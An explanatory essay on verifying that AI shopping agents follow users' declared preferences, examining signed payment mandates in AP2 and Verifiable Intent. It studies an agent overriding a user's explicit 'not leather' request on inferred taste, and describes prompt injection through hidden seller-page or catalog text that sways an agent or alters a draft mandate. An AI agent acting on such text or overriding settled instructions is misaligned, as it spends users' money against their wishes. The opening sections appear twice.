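# Verifying that AI agents follow the preferences their users declare

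## Declared, inferred and manipulated preferences, and what can be verified about them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by buying goods, sending messages or moving appointments. Companies now sell such agents to the public. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported at the start of December that OpenAI was giving more users access to its Dots assistants, which can proactively complete tasks on a user's computer. Meta sells a rival called Muse. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), these agents can access emails, logins, calendar events and, in some cases, phone notifications.

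An agent with that much access can be told what its user wants or infer it from the user's records. Sellers and advertisers also have reasons to influence what it concludes. A receipt shows what the agent bought, but not whether the purchase came from the user's instructions, the agent's inference or a seller's influence. The difference matters when someone decides whether to trust an agent with a payment card, and later if a user disputes a charge.

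An agent's *preference model* is whatever it uses to represent what the user wants, such as an instruction, a stored profile or a predictor trained on past behavior. A *declared preference* is one that the user stated or approved, in words, settings or a signed record. An *inferred preference* is one that the agent or its provider guessed from behavior, history or the habits of similar people. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls these explicit and implicit preferences, and notes that an agent can take in explicit preferences without further inference. A *manipulated preference* is a declared or inferred preference that an interested party shifted by means the user would not accept if aware of them.

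### A pair of running shoes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes that cost under $120, are not leather and are returnable. The user's past orders show a liking for leather. The shop has three pairs in the right size. The mesh pair costs $110, is returnable and comes from a brand the user has bought before. The leather pair costs $115 and is also returnable. The third pair is synthetic and costs $85, but it cannot be returned. The seller's page promotes this pair with a countdown clock and a false notice that only one remains.

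When all three pairs are in stock, each preference model leads to a different pair, so the purchase reveals which model the agent followed. Small changes in the stock remove that information.

| What the agent acts on | All three pairs in stock | Leather pair sold out | Leather pair sold out, and the final-sale pair is leather |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's declaration | Mesh | Mesh | Mesh |
| The user's order history | Leather | Mesh | Final sale |
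| The seller's page | Final sale | Final sale | Final sale |

When the leather pair sells out, an agent relying on order history buys the familiar brand, which is also what an agent following the user's declared preferences would have bought. When the only leather pair left is the final-sale one, an agent manipulated by the countdown clock makes the same mistake as an agent that only knows its user likes leather. Anyone investigating the complaint would want to know which of these caused the mistake, since correcting a stale profile will not protect an agent against hostile pages.

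### When guessing serves the user better

People leave things out when they declare their preferences, so a good agent has to do more than follow the declaration. Even the shoe request doesn't specify color or cushioning, so any agent that completes it has to guess something. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. In their experiment, an AI model predicted people's decisions slightly better from past choices than from written instructions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between agents that do what the user instructs, what the user intends, and what the user's behavior reveals they prefer. He reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers that nobody wants extremely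 literal obedience.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. In their model a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The two share a reward

R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in situation s and θ holds the weight the human places on each feature. The human knows θ. The robot has to estimate it from the orders so far. The human is also fallible, and gives good orders more often than bad ones without always giving the best. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it can expect from acting on its estimate instead of obeying:

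Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)].

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot never has a negative Δ if it acts on the average θ given everything the human has ordered. Such a robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational, and its eventual gain grows as the human's orders get worse. In the shoe example, this agent buys leather despite the user's request not to, because a dozen earlier orders outweigh that one request.

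The result depends on the robot having the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks a feature the human cares about obeys less than it should, and may do worse than one that obeys blindly. They recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now. The model also assumes that the human's preferences, θ, don't change. This assumption seems to me more worrying for shopping, because an agent that makes it will treat a user who gave up leather last month as having misspoken.

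## Declared, inferred and manipulated preferences, and what can be verified about them

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, for example by buying goods, sending messages or moving appointments. Companies now sell such agents to the public. In *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, Forlini (2026) reported at the start of December that OpenAI was giving more users access to its Dots assistants, which can proactively complete tasks on a user's computer. Meta offers a rival called Muse. According to Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, these agents can access emails, logins, calendar events and, in some cases, phone notifications.

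An agent with that much access can learn what its user wants by being told or by inferring it from the user's records. Sellers and advertisers have reasons to influence what it concludes. A receipt shows what the agent bought, but not whether the purchase came from the user's instructions, the agent's inference or a seller's influence. That difference matters when someone decides whether to trust an agent with a payment card, and later if a user disputes a charge.

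An agent's preference model is whatever it uses to represent what the user wants. This may be an instruction, a stored profile or a predictor trained on past behavior. A *declared preference* is one that the user stated or approved, in words, settings or a signed record. An *inferred preference* is one that the agent or its provider guessed from behavior, history or the habits of similar people. The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) calls these explicit and implicit preferences, and notes that an agent can take in explicit preferences without further inference. A *manipulated preference* is a declared or inferred preference that an interested party shifted by means the user would not accept if aware of them.

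### A pair of running shoes

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes that cost under $120, are not leather and are returnable. The user's past orders show a liking for leather. The shop has three pairs in the right size. The mesh pair costs $110, is returnable and comes from a brand the user has bought before. The leather pair costs $115 and is also returnable. The synthetic pair costs $85 and cannot be returned. The seller's page promotes the synthetic pair with a countdown clock and a false notice that it is the last pair left.

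When all three pairs are in stock, the purchase shows which preference model the agent followed, because each model leads to a different pair. Small changes in the stock make the purchase uninformative.

| What the agent acts on | All three pairs in stock | Leather pair sold out | Leather pair sold out, and the final-sale pair is leather too |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's declaration | Mesh | Mesh | Mesh |
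| The user's order history | Leather | Mesh | Final sale |
| The seller's page | Final sale | Final sale | Final sale |

When the leather pair sells out, an agent relying on order history buys the familiar brand, as would an agent following the user's declared preferences. When the only leather left is the final-sale pair, an agent swayed by the countdown clock and an agent relying on a record of its user's taste both make the mistake of buying it. Anyone investigating the complaint would want to know which had happened, because correcting a stale profile does not protect an agent from manipulative pages.

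### When guessing serves the user better

A good agent sometimes has to go beyond what its user declared, because people leave things out. Even the shoe request leaves color and cushioning open, so any agent that completes it has to guess something. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a hypothetical traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets an extremely long layover on a nonrefundable ticket. In the paper's experiment, an AI model predicted people's decisions slightly better from their past choices than from their written instructions. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between following a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, and the preferences that the person's behavior reveals. It reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers against extremely literal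 obedience.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, turned this intuition into a theorem. In their model a human gives a robot an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The two share a reward

R(s, a) = θᵀφ(s, a),

where φ(s, a) lists the features of action a in situation s and θ holds the weight the human places on each feature. The human knows θ. The robot has to estimate it from the orders so far. The human is also fallible, and gives good orders more often than bad ones without always giving the best. The robot's *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it can expect from acting on its estimate instead of obeying:

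Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, human's order)].

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot never has a negative Δ if it acts on its average estimate of θ, given everything the human has ordered. Such a robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational, and its eventual gain is larger when the human's orders are worse. In the shoe example, this agent buys leather despite the user's request not to, because a dozen earlier orders outweigh that one request.

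The guarantee depends on the robot having the right model of the human. A robot whose model lacks a feature the human cares about obeys less than it should and may do worse than one that obeys blindly, so Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience for now. Their model also assumes that θ is fixed, which is a large assumption for shopping. If a user gave up leather last month, an agent built on this model would treat the user's new instructions as errors. Gabriel adds that many different goals can explain the same behavior, and that people's choices reflect addiction and ignorance as well as considered preferences.

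Inference also makes an agent harder to check. In Milli and colleagues' model, Δ can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys, so nobody can audit an agent that improves on its user's words simply by comparing its actions with those words. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent infer what the user left open, such as color, but not override what the user settled, such as leather. Designers of payment protocols for agents follow a similar principle, favoring verifiable intent over inferred action.

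### What makes a preference manipulated

"Declared" and "inferred" describe how the agent learned a preference, whereas "manipulated" describes what caused the preference. Even a clearly declared preference can result from manipulation, so the three terms do not form a single scale of trustworthiness.

| | No interested party bent it | An interested party bent it |
|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | The user asks for returnable, non-leather shoes under $120. | The user believes the false "last pair" notice and tells the agent to forget about returns. |
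| **Inferred** | The agent guesses from past orders that the user likes leather. | Text hidden in the seller's page leads the agent to conclude that the user does not care about returns. |

The hidden text is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places words in material the agent reads and the agent treats them as an instruction. Slower influence on the user can also produce a case in the same cell. If a shop has put leather at the top of every search for years, the user's order history may show a liking for leather that the shop partly created.

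Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Most people call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which is a problem for one influential account that equates manipulation with hidden influence. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no consensus definition, but they found that definitions depend on whether the system has an incentive to change the person, acts with intent, influences the person covertly and does harm.

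The test of what the user would accept if aware of it includes incentive, since an interested party has to be involved, but it requires neither intent nor harm. A ranking system trained on clicks can learn to exploit people without anyone having planned it, and the user may even end up liking the shoes. The test replaces covertness with the question of whether the user would object if aware of the influence. It therefore covers hidden text as well as nagging, which a user can notice and still object to. A page that truthfully explains why mesh dries faster passes the test, although it too changes what the user wants.

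Philosophers of autonomy ask a similar hypothetical question. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes a test by John Christman: a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development while attending to the process, or would not have resisted had they attended. Christman also required that the lack of resistance not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and that the reflection be minimally rational and free of self-deception. These extra conditions matter because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out, manipulation can taint a person's judgments about their own desires as much as the desires themselves. A user's later statement that the countdown clock was fair is therefore only weak evidence that it was.

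In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a more general worry, drawing on decades of research suggesting that people often form preferences when asked for them. For example, patients favor a treatment more when a doctor gives its survival rate than when the doctor gives the equivalent death rate. On this view, an agent that asks "Shall I get the last pair before it goes?" helps produce the answer it then records. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a system's success in satisfying expressed preferences cannot show whether it respects its users or wins their compliance by shaping what they want. They consider some influence unavoidable and call for limits on it.

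Users seem to care who holds inferences about them and for what purpose. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), participants rated their comfort with the AI platform having such inferences at an average of 3.75 out of 5, though answers varied widely. They were less comfortable with advertisers having them, because they feared advertisers would exploit information such as health conditions or worries about status. Accurate inferences about a user's preferences can therefore be used to manipulate those preferences.

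### Five claims about one purchase

To show that an agent followed its user's declared preferences, a verifier must establish five claims: provenance, translation, compliance, dependence and freedom from manipulation. Each claim can be true even if the next one is false.

*Provenance* is the claim that a recorded preference came from the user. For example, a user might use a phone to sign a record that requires a price under $120, a material other than leather, and the option to return the item. A valid signature is good evidence of who approved the record.

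It is much weaker evidence of *translation*, the claim that the record matches what the user meant. The user meant a refund, but the record has a yes-or-no field for returns, and a shop that offers only store credit answers yes. Meaning can also be lost earlier, when users put their wishes into words, as happened to the traveler with the long layover.

*Compliance* is the claim that the agent's action satisfies the record. Suppose the record now specifies a refund, as the user meant, but the agent buys the final-sale pair anyway. Ordinary software can catch this because price, material and return terms are constraints, meaning conditions a program can compare with the order.

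Now suppose the leather pair has sold out and the agent buys the mesh pair because it recognizes the brand. The purchase meets every constraint but fails *dependence*, the claim that the agent chose the shoes because of the declaration and not because of another preference model. This agent would have bought the same shoes without any declaration, and it will buy leather as soon as leather is back in stock. To detect this, someone has to change the declaration, keep the history and the seller's page the same, and see whether the purchase changes, because the receipt and the signed record don't show what the agent would have bought under a different declaration.

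*Freedom from manipulation* is the claim that no interested party distorted the declaration or the agent's reading of it. Here the user believes the false notice, drops the condition on returns, signs a new record and receives the final-sale pair. The signature is real, the record is accurate, the purchase satisfies it, and a different declaration would have led to a different purchase. The agent has done nothing wrong, and testing it further will not reveal the problem, because the seller's notice misled the user before the user signed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation notes a common view that manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If that is right, a signature obtained this way authorizes less than it appears to.

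Nor does success on a later claim vouch for an earlier one. An agent can comply perfectly with a record that somebody forged.

### Suitability and permission

Even if the mesh pair the agent has found meets every condition, the agent may still need to ask the user before paying. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) write φ(p, u) for how well product p fits user u, on a scale from 0 to 1, and π(p, e, u) for the furthest action the agent may appropriately take without asking, given the evidence e. They argue that a high φ does not imply a high π, because permission also depends on whether the product information resolves the user's stated concern, whether the user can undo the purchase, how the price compares with the user's limit, and whether there is genuine time pressure. Having a payment card on file makes the purchase technically possible but establishes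 neither fit nor permission.

Shimizu and colleagues tested how far people would let an agent go, using shopping and hotel scenarios built from real purchase histories and reviews. Fifteen people acted as the user and chose the furthest step they would allow: don't buy, confirm first or buy automatically. In the most favorable scenarios, the item matched the user's taste, the information was complete, the purchase was reversible and the price was normal. Even then, only 26 of 63 judgments allowed automatic purchase, while 33 asked for confirmation and 4 refused. The participants came from the researchers' own network and agreed little with one another, so the exact split deserves little weight. But a survey of 25,590 people that Shimizu and colleagues cite also found reluctance to allow automatic purchases. In that survey, 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten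 would let an agent complete the purchase autonomously.

An agent commits *overreach* when it goes further without asking than its user would have allowed, even if it buys exactly the right shoes. A user can also declare permission, an agent can infer it and a seller can manipulate it, so the five claims apply to permission separately. Order history is a particularly poor guide to permission. A dozen orders for leather shoes are decent evidence of taste, but the user placed them personally, so they do not show that the user would have let an agent place them.

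## Signed records of what a user authorized an agent to buy

A shopper's click on a website's "buy" button is evidence that the shopper wanted the order on the screen. When an agent shops alone, the user doesn't click anything. Payment companies want to use a *mandate* instead, which is a signed digital record of what a user has authorized an agent to do. A *closed* mandate fixes one transaction, such as one pair of shoes at one price from one shop. An *open* mandate sets limits and lets the agent find a transaction within them.

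Google announced a design for such records, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Mastercard followed in March 2026 with Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported in April that both companies had contributed their designs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association known for its work on replacing passwords with passkeys. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group that is developing specifications from the two designs. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates a user's consent, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. In practice the two overlap, because each has its own signed mandates and constraints. Both are unfinished, with AP2 at version 0.2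 and Verifiable Intent a 0.1 draft.

### Signatures, hashes and selective disclosure

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to compute a signature from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the file hasn't changed since. The check identifies only the key, so whether it shows that a particular person signed the file depends on who could use that key.

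A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, and finding a second file with the same hash is infeasible. A payment record that contains the hash of an order therefore refers only to that order.

Selective disclosure lets someone show part of a signed record and keep the rest private. The signer signs a list of hashes, one for each field, rather than the fields themselves. The holder gives a recipient only the fields it needs, and the recipient hashes them and checks that the results are in the signed list. The signer also mixes a random value into each field before hashing it, so that a shop can't find a hidden budget by hashing every plausible amount.

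### Who does what in AP2

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the product, assembles the order and carries out the purchase. The merchant fulfills the order. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's payment methods and releases one only for an authorized payment. The merchant payment processor handles the payment. The *trusted surface* is the screen where the user reads and approves a mandate. One company may play several roles, so the agent's maker can also run the trusted surface.

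The trusted surface must be deterministic software with no language model, because a model could show the user one order and obtain a signature on another. AP2 allows the merchant, the processor and the credential provider to communicate through language models, but any check on a mandate must run in deterministic code.

Each purchase involves two mandates. The *checkout mandate* covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The *payment mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom, and from which card or account. It goes to the credential provider, the card network and the payment processor. The payment mandate contains a hash of the merchant's signed order, which links the two mandates without revealing to the card network what the user bought.

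### Buying with the user present and absent

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the resulting order. The agent drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and sends them to the trusted surface. The user reads the final order and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent then sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, who compares the mandate with the order and starts the payment. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts. According to AP2's own documentation, an ordinary online checkout could often do the same job, since the user approves the final order anyway.

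The signed record matters more when the user is absent. Version 0.2 added this mode, which the FIDO Alliance describes as a key addition. AP2's documentation gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage, as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. The purchase then goes as follows:

1. The agent tells the user what it thinks it should buy, and drafts open mandates containing the limits.
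2. The user reads and approves these on the trusted surface, which signs them. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The user leaves. When the agent finds a suitable order, the merchant signs it, and the agent drafts closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own key.
4. The agent presents the open and closed mandates together. Each recipient checks that the closed mandate stays within the limits of the open one.

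| Who checks | What they receive | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandates | The signatures, the hash of the order, and the limits on items and merchants |
| Credential provider, and the card network where it takes part | Payment mandates | The signatures, and the limits on amount, payee, payment method and dates |
| Merchant payment processor | The payment token | That the token is for this order |

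A merchant or credential provider must treat any constraint it does not recognize as failed. It can then ask that the user return and approve the order personally. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate for a second order until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, because a compromised agent could otherwise use one approval to buy ten pairs of shoes. Credential providers and networks may enforce this rule themselves by refusing overlapping mandates.

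These checks are only useful if merchants require them. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which connects AP2 to a wider standard for online shopping, makes them compulsory once a shopping platform and a merchant have both declared support. The merchant must then refuse to complete any checkout that lacks a checkout mandate.

### A $199 shoe and a $200 cap

AP2's documentation works through one purchase with the user absent. The user wants a gold limited-edition sneaker in women's size 9. The open checkout mandate allows one unit of that item, listed by its product ID, from a single shop called Demo Merchant. The open payment mandate allows a payment of between 0 and 20,000 cents to the same shop. Both expire after an hour. The agent finds the sneaker for $199, and since

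0 ≤ 19,900 ≤ 20,000,

the payment is within the cap.

The purchase fails if Demo Merchant adds a $12 delivery charge or if the agent orders the silver version of the sneaker, which has a different product ID. The table gives the result of each check if all of them run.

| Constraint | Who checks it | Gold at $199 | Gold at $199 plus $12 delivery | Silver at $199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The item is the gold sneaker | Merchant | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
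| The seller is Demo Merchant | Merchant | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The total is at most 20,000 cents | Credential provider | Pass (19,900) | **Fail (21,100)** | Pass (19,900) |
| The payee is Demo Merchant | Credential provider | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the delivery case, the credential provider refuses to release a token and sends the agent a signed receipt recording the error. The agent cannot raise the cap, because changing the open mandate would invalidate its signature. It can look for free delivery before the hour is up, or ask the user for a new mandate.

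The silver sneaker gets further because the credential provider does not receive the list of permitted items. It sees a payment of $199 to an approved shop and releases the token. Only the merchant, who profits from the sale, compares the item with the list. A merchant who skipped this check would risk discovery later, because anyone resolving a dispute has to repeat the merchant's checks on the saved mandate. But somebody has to raise the dispute first and obtain the mandate, and AP2 does not yet specify how long anyone must keep mandates or how to retrieve them.

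Signed records are good evidence of compliance for amount, payee and item, because an outsider can rerun the comparison and get the same answer without trusting the agent. This requires that everyone use the same units. AP2 defines the cap as a whole number of cents, but the example beside that definition has a maximum of 100.50. A credential provider that read a cap of 20,000 cents as dollars would allow a purchase of up to $20,000 instead of $200.

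### Verifiable Intent's three layers

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) links similar records in a chain. Each record specifies the key that may sign the next, so a merchant or card network can trace an agent's signature back to the user and from there to the company that issued the user's payment credential.

| Layer | Signer | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
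| 2, user confirms the order | User's device | The final order and payment | About 15 minutes |
| 2, agent acts alone | User's device | The limits on the purchase and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, only when the agent acts alone | Agent | The final payment, for the network, and the final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

In an example from the specification, a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a particular shop. Months earlier, the credential provider issued layer 1. The user's phone signs layer 2, which contains the $300 limit and the shop's name. After the agent chooses a racket, it signs the two halves of layer 3. Both halves contain the same hash of the order, so the agent cannot show the network one purchase and the merchant another.

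The lifetimes reflect how much each signature permits. Layer 3 covers a single order that is about to go through, so five minutes is enough. An open layer 2 can last a month, during which prices, stock and the user's wishes may change. If a user gives up leather on the third day, their mandate for leather boots is still valid on the thirtieth unless someone cancels it. AP2's documentation recommends using the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and recommends that agent makers give users a way to manage their active mandates.

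### Budgets that run over time

A spending limit that covers several purchases is harder to check than the sneaker mandate, for which the credential provider has all the information it needs. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase, for $70, is within the limit, and the next two may be as well. The fourth could exceed it, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

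AP2 has a budget constraint for mandates that an agent may use repeatedly. If S is the total already spent under the mandate, a is the new amount and B is the budget, the payment may go ahead only if

S + a ≤ B,

after which a becomes part of S. Suppose the second and third grocery orders cost $85 and $80. Then S is 70 + 85 + 80 = $235, and a fourth order of $70 would bring the total to $305. The agent's signature on that fourth order would be perfectly valid, and $70 is far below $300. Only someone who knows S can tell that the order breaks the limit.

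A single credential provider that handles every payment can keep that total itself. If the user lets the agent choose between two cards from different providers, each provider may see only part of the spending. AP2's rule also adds payments to S but has no step for subtracting refunds. The budget constraint consists of a maximum and a currency, with no period, so S does not reset each month. Setting AP2's separate frequency constraint to "monthly" would limit the agent to one grocery order a month, not reset S. The user would have to sign a new $300 mandate every month, or developers would have to define a new kind of constraint.

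In September, EMVCo (2026), which manages the EMV specifications for card payments, published a draft framework for cases like this. It proposes *Intent Services*, a shared layer in which the parties to a payment could register, look up and update what a consumer has authorized before, during and after a transaction. For the groceries, that layer could hold the running total and show whether the permission was still active. EMVCo presents it as a complement to Verifiable Intent's cryptographic proof, because a signature records what the user approved at one moment but not what has happened since.

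A shared record of everything a consumer has authorized reduces privacy because it gathers together information that selective disclosure would limit to what each company needs to see. The draft would let only authorized parties retrieve the record, so how well it protects privacy depends heavily on who counts as authorized. For now, no company has to adopt any of this. EMVCo took comments until 30 September, and PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the framework as under development two days later.

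### When the agent's provider signs for the user

In AP2's sneaker example, the key that signs the open mandates belongs to the agent's provider. The user's own key does not appear anywhere, which matters for tracing where the mandates came from.

AP2 supports two arrangements for signing mandates. In the first, a bank or another issuer gives the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs mandates with that credential's key. Merchants and payment companies rely on the issuer to guarantee that the trusted surface signs only with the user's consent. In the second, called the Trusted Agent Provider model, the company that supplies the agent runs the trusted surface, asks the user for approval and signs with its own key. The Universal Commerce Protocol also allows the second arrangement and requires a platform that uses it to publish at least one key so that merchants can check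 its signatures.

The second arrangement is easier to set up because users need no special credential. But the signature proves only that the provider's key signed the mandate, so a merchant has to rely on the provider's word that the user saw and approved it. AP2 requires providers to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach and to use it only through the trusted surface, but a merchant cannot tell from a mandate whether the provider has complied. If a fault let the agent trigger signatures directly, those mandates would look the same as ones that users had approved.

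A signature made with a key the provider holds may be acceptable evidence in a dispute between a user and a merchant, because the provider has no obvious stake in the outcome. It is much weaker when the user's complaint is against the provider. A user who says they never approved the gold sneaker would be arguing with the company that built the agent, designed the approval screen and held the key. A signature from the user's own device, as in Verifiable Intent's second layer, is better evidence because the provider could not produce it alone, but it doesn't show how carefully the user read the screen.

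### The agent drafts what the user signs

Signed records do little to detect when an agent has mistranslated what the user wants. In AP2, the shopping agent works out what the user wants and then writes the contents of the mandate. The protocol doesn't cover how the agent works this out.

The running shoes in the earlier example had to cost under $120, be returnable and contain no leather. The price condition becomes a cap of 11,999 cents. The other two conditions have no equivalent, because AP2 defines only two constraints for checkout mandates: a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items. The agent can get around this by reading the shop's pages, deciding which shoes are returnable and free of leather, and listing their product IDs. But if it misreads a returns policy, it can put the final-sale pair on the list. If the user then signs, the merchant will find the pair's product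 ID on the list and every check will pass.

The signed records may even contain the evidence needed to catch the mistake. In the sneaker example, the merchant's signed order includes the words "30-day returns". Those words would help the user if the merchant later refused a refund, but no constraint compares them with what the user asked for.

Developers can add constraints to AP2 if they specify a name, a data format and a rule for checking them. Others are proposing additions to Verifiable Intent. Borthwick and Msebenzi, for example, outline a family of constraints on conditions at the moment of execution. Merchants must reject any constraint they do not recognize, which is safe but makes new constraints awkward to introduce. Until most merchants support a "returnable" constraint, an agent will often be unable to finish a purchase alone if the user insists on one.

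Version 0.1 of AP2 recorded more of what the user meant. Its mandate for purchases made in the user's absence could include criteria such as refundability, as well as a "prompt playback", the agent's plain-language account of what the user had asked for. Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat the request back to the user, but its mandate formats have no field for the wording. With a recorded playback, someone investigating the final-sale shoes could have compared it with the user's original message and seen whether the agent lost the condition on returns before or after the user signed.

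Verifiable Intent has a similar gap. Its specification requires software to enforce the limits on amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, but treats product name, brand, color and size as informational. A user who asks for blue shoes in size 9 may therefore have a signed record of "blue" and "size 9" that no software compares with the order. AP2's item check would have caught a wrong size in the sneaker example because the product ID included the size, but it would miss the error if a shop used one ID for every size.

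The publicity for Verifiable Intent is more ambitious than the draft. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduces it as an answer to how people can know that an agent is doing exactly what they asked. Mastercard is more careful in a separate report, where it says the harder question is whether an agent's action still reflects what the user intended when the payment is technically authorized.

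The best safeguard against a bad translation is the user, who can read the mandate before signing it. This is fairly easy when the mandate contains one finished order. An open mandate with thirty product IDs is much harder to check, because the user would have to look up each shoe to discover that one of them cannot be returned.

### What happens inside the limits

An open mandate lets the agent choose what to buy within set limits, and the record doesn't include the reasons for the agent's choice. An agent that bought the mesh running shoes because it recognized the brand would present the same mandates and receive the same receipts as one that bought them after considering the user's request.

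Enforcement does give the declaration some influence, since a $100 cap would have blocked the purchase of the $110 mesh pair. But the ability to block a purchase doesn't show that the agent's choice depended on the declaration. The agent may even have inferred the limits from the user's order history before the user approved and signed them.

Signed records also cannot rule out manipulation. AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. If hidden text on a web page leads the agent to a bad product, AP2's position is that the constraints still hold, so the worst case is "strictly bounded".

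This protects the user, but how much depends on how tight the mandate is. With the sneaker mandate, a hijacked agent can spend at most $200, at one shop, on the shoe the user approved. With the tennis mandate, it can buy the worst racket in the shop for $299, and under Verifiable Intent the software would not flag a grip of the wrong size. A tighter mandate would prevent this, but the more exactly the user specifies the racket, the less shopping is left for the agent to do.

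The bound also applies only after the user has signed. To list acceptable product IDs, the agent must first get them, most likely from the seller's catalog. Hidden text in the catalog could cause the agent to add a product to the draft mandate or raise the cap, and the only remaining safeguard would be the user's reading of the trusted surface. Red-team experiments on AP2 have tested such attacks.

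Merchants can influence the result openly. AP2 lets them send the agent special offers and suggestions for more expensive or additional products, which the agent should pass on to the user. Some of these will be useful, but a false notice like the one about the last pair of shoes could reach the user the same way, and every signature would still be valid.

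## Extending signed authorization from purchases to other actions

Agents also send email, decline meetings and delete files, and users may want the same evidence for those actions that a signed mandate provides for a purchase. Purchases have several features that make them unusually easy to verify, so how much of that evidence users can get depends on the action.

A purchase has only a few fields, such as item, price, seller and date, that cover most of what can go wrong, and software can compare each of them with a limit. A purchase is also a single event, so the obvious time to compare them is just before payment. The payment provider is often a separate company that may have to cover a fraudulent charge, which gives it a reason to check. The purchase leaves a receipt that an investigator can later compare with the mandate. If these safeguards fail, the user can often get the money back.

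Some purchases lack one of these features. Cryptocurrency payments, for example, are hard to reverse. In *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, Acharya (2025) proposes keeping the user's money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays only if the agent presents proof of the user's authorization. This strict check before payment compensates for the lack of a refund. Many actions other than purchases also need a strict check beforehand because nobody can undo them.

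| Action | Few fields? | Discrete event? | Outsider with a reason to check? | Receipt? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | Yes | Yes | Yes, the payment provider | Yes | Usually |
| Signing a contract | Yes for a known document, no for its terms | Yes | The other party, but only on whether the agent may sign | The signed document | Rarely |
| Sharing personal data | Yes for the data, no for its later use | Yes | Sometimes, the organization holding the data | An access log | No |
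| Changing a calendar | Mostly | Yes | No | A change log | Mostly |
| Deleting files | Yes | Yes | No | A deletion log | Only with a backup |
| Sending an email | Yes for recipients, no for the text | Yes | No | The sent copy | No |
| Negotiating | No | No | No, the other side gains from the agent's mistakes | A transcript | Offers sometimes, disclosures never |

Signing a contract is the action most like making a purchase. The other party wants the contract to be enforceable, so it has a reason to check that the agent was allowed to sign, but not that the terms suit the user. A user can easily describe which files an agent may delete, but that limit is hard to enforce because the storage service loses little if the agent deletes the wrong folder. With email, software can check the recipients but not whether the user would have written the message.

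Negotiation is the hardest case. Suppose an agent is selling its user's car and must get at least $8,000. Checking the final price is easy, but a buyer who does the checking can see the minimum and offer only that. AP2 reduces this problem for purchases by putting the spending limit in the payment mandate, which the merchant does not normally need to see. Acharya suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would let an agent prove that a price is within a limit without revealing the limit. Neither method can show whether a better negotiator would have got a higher price.

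### AP2's general model

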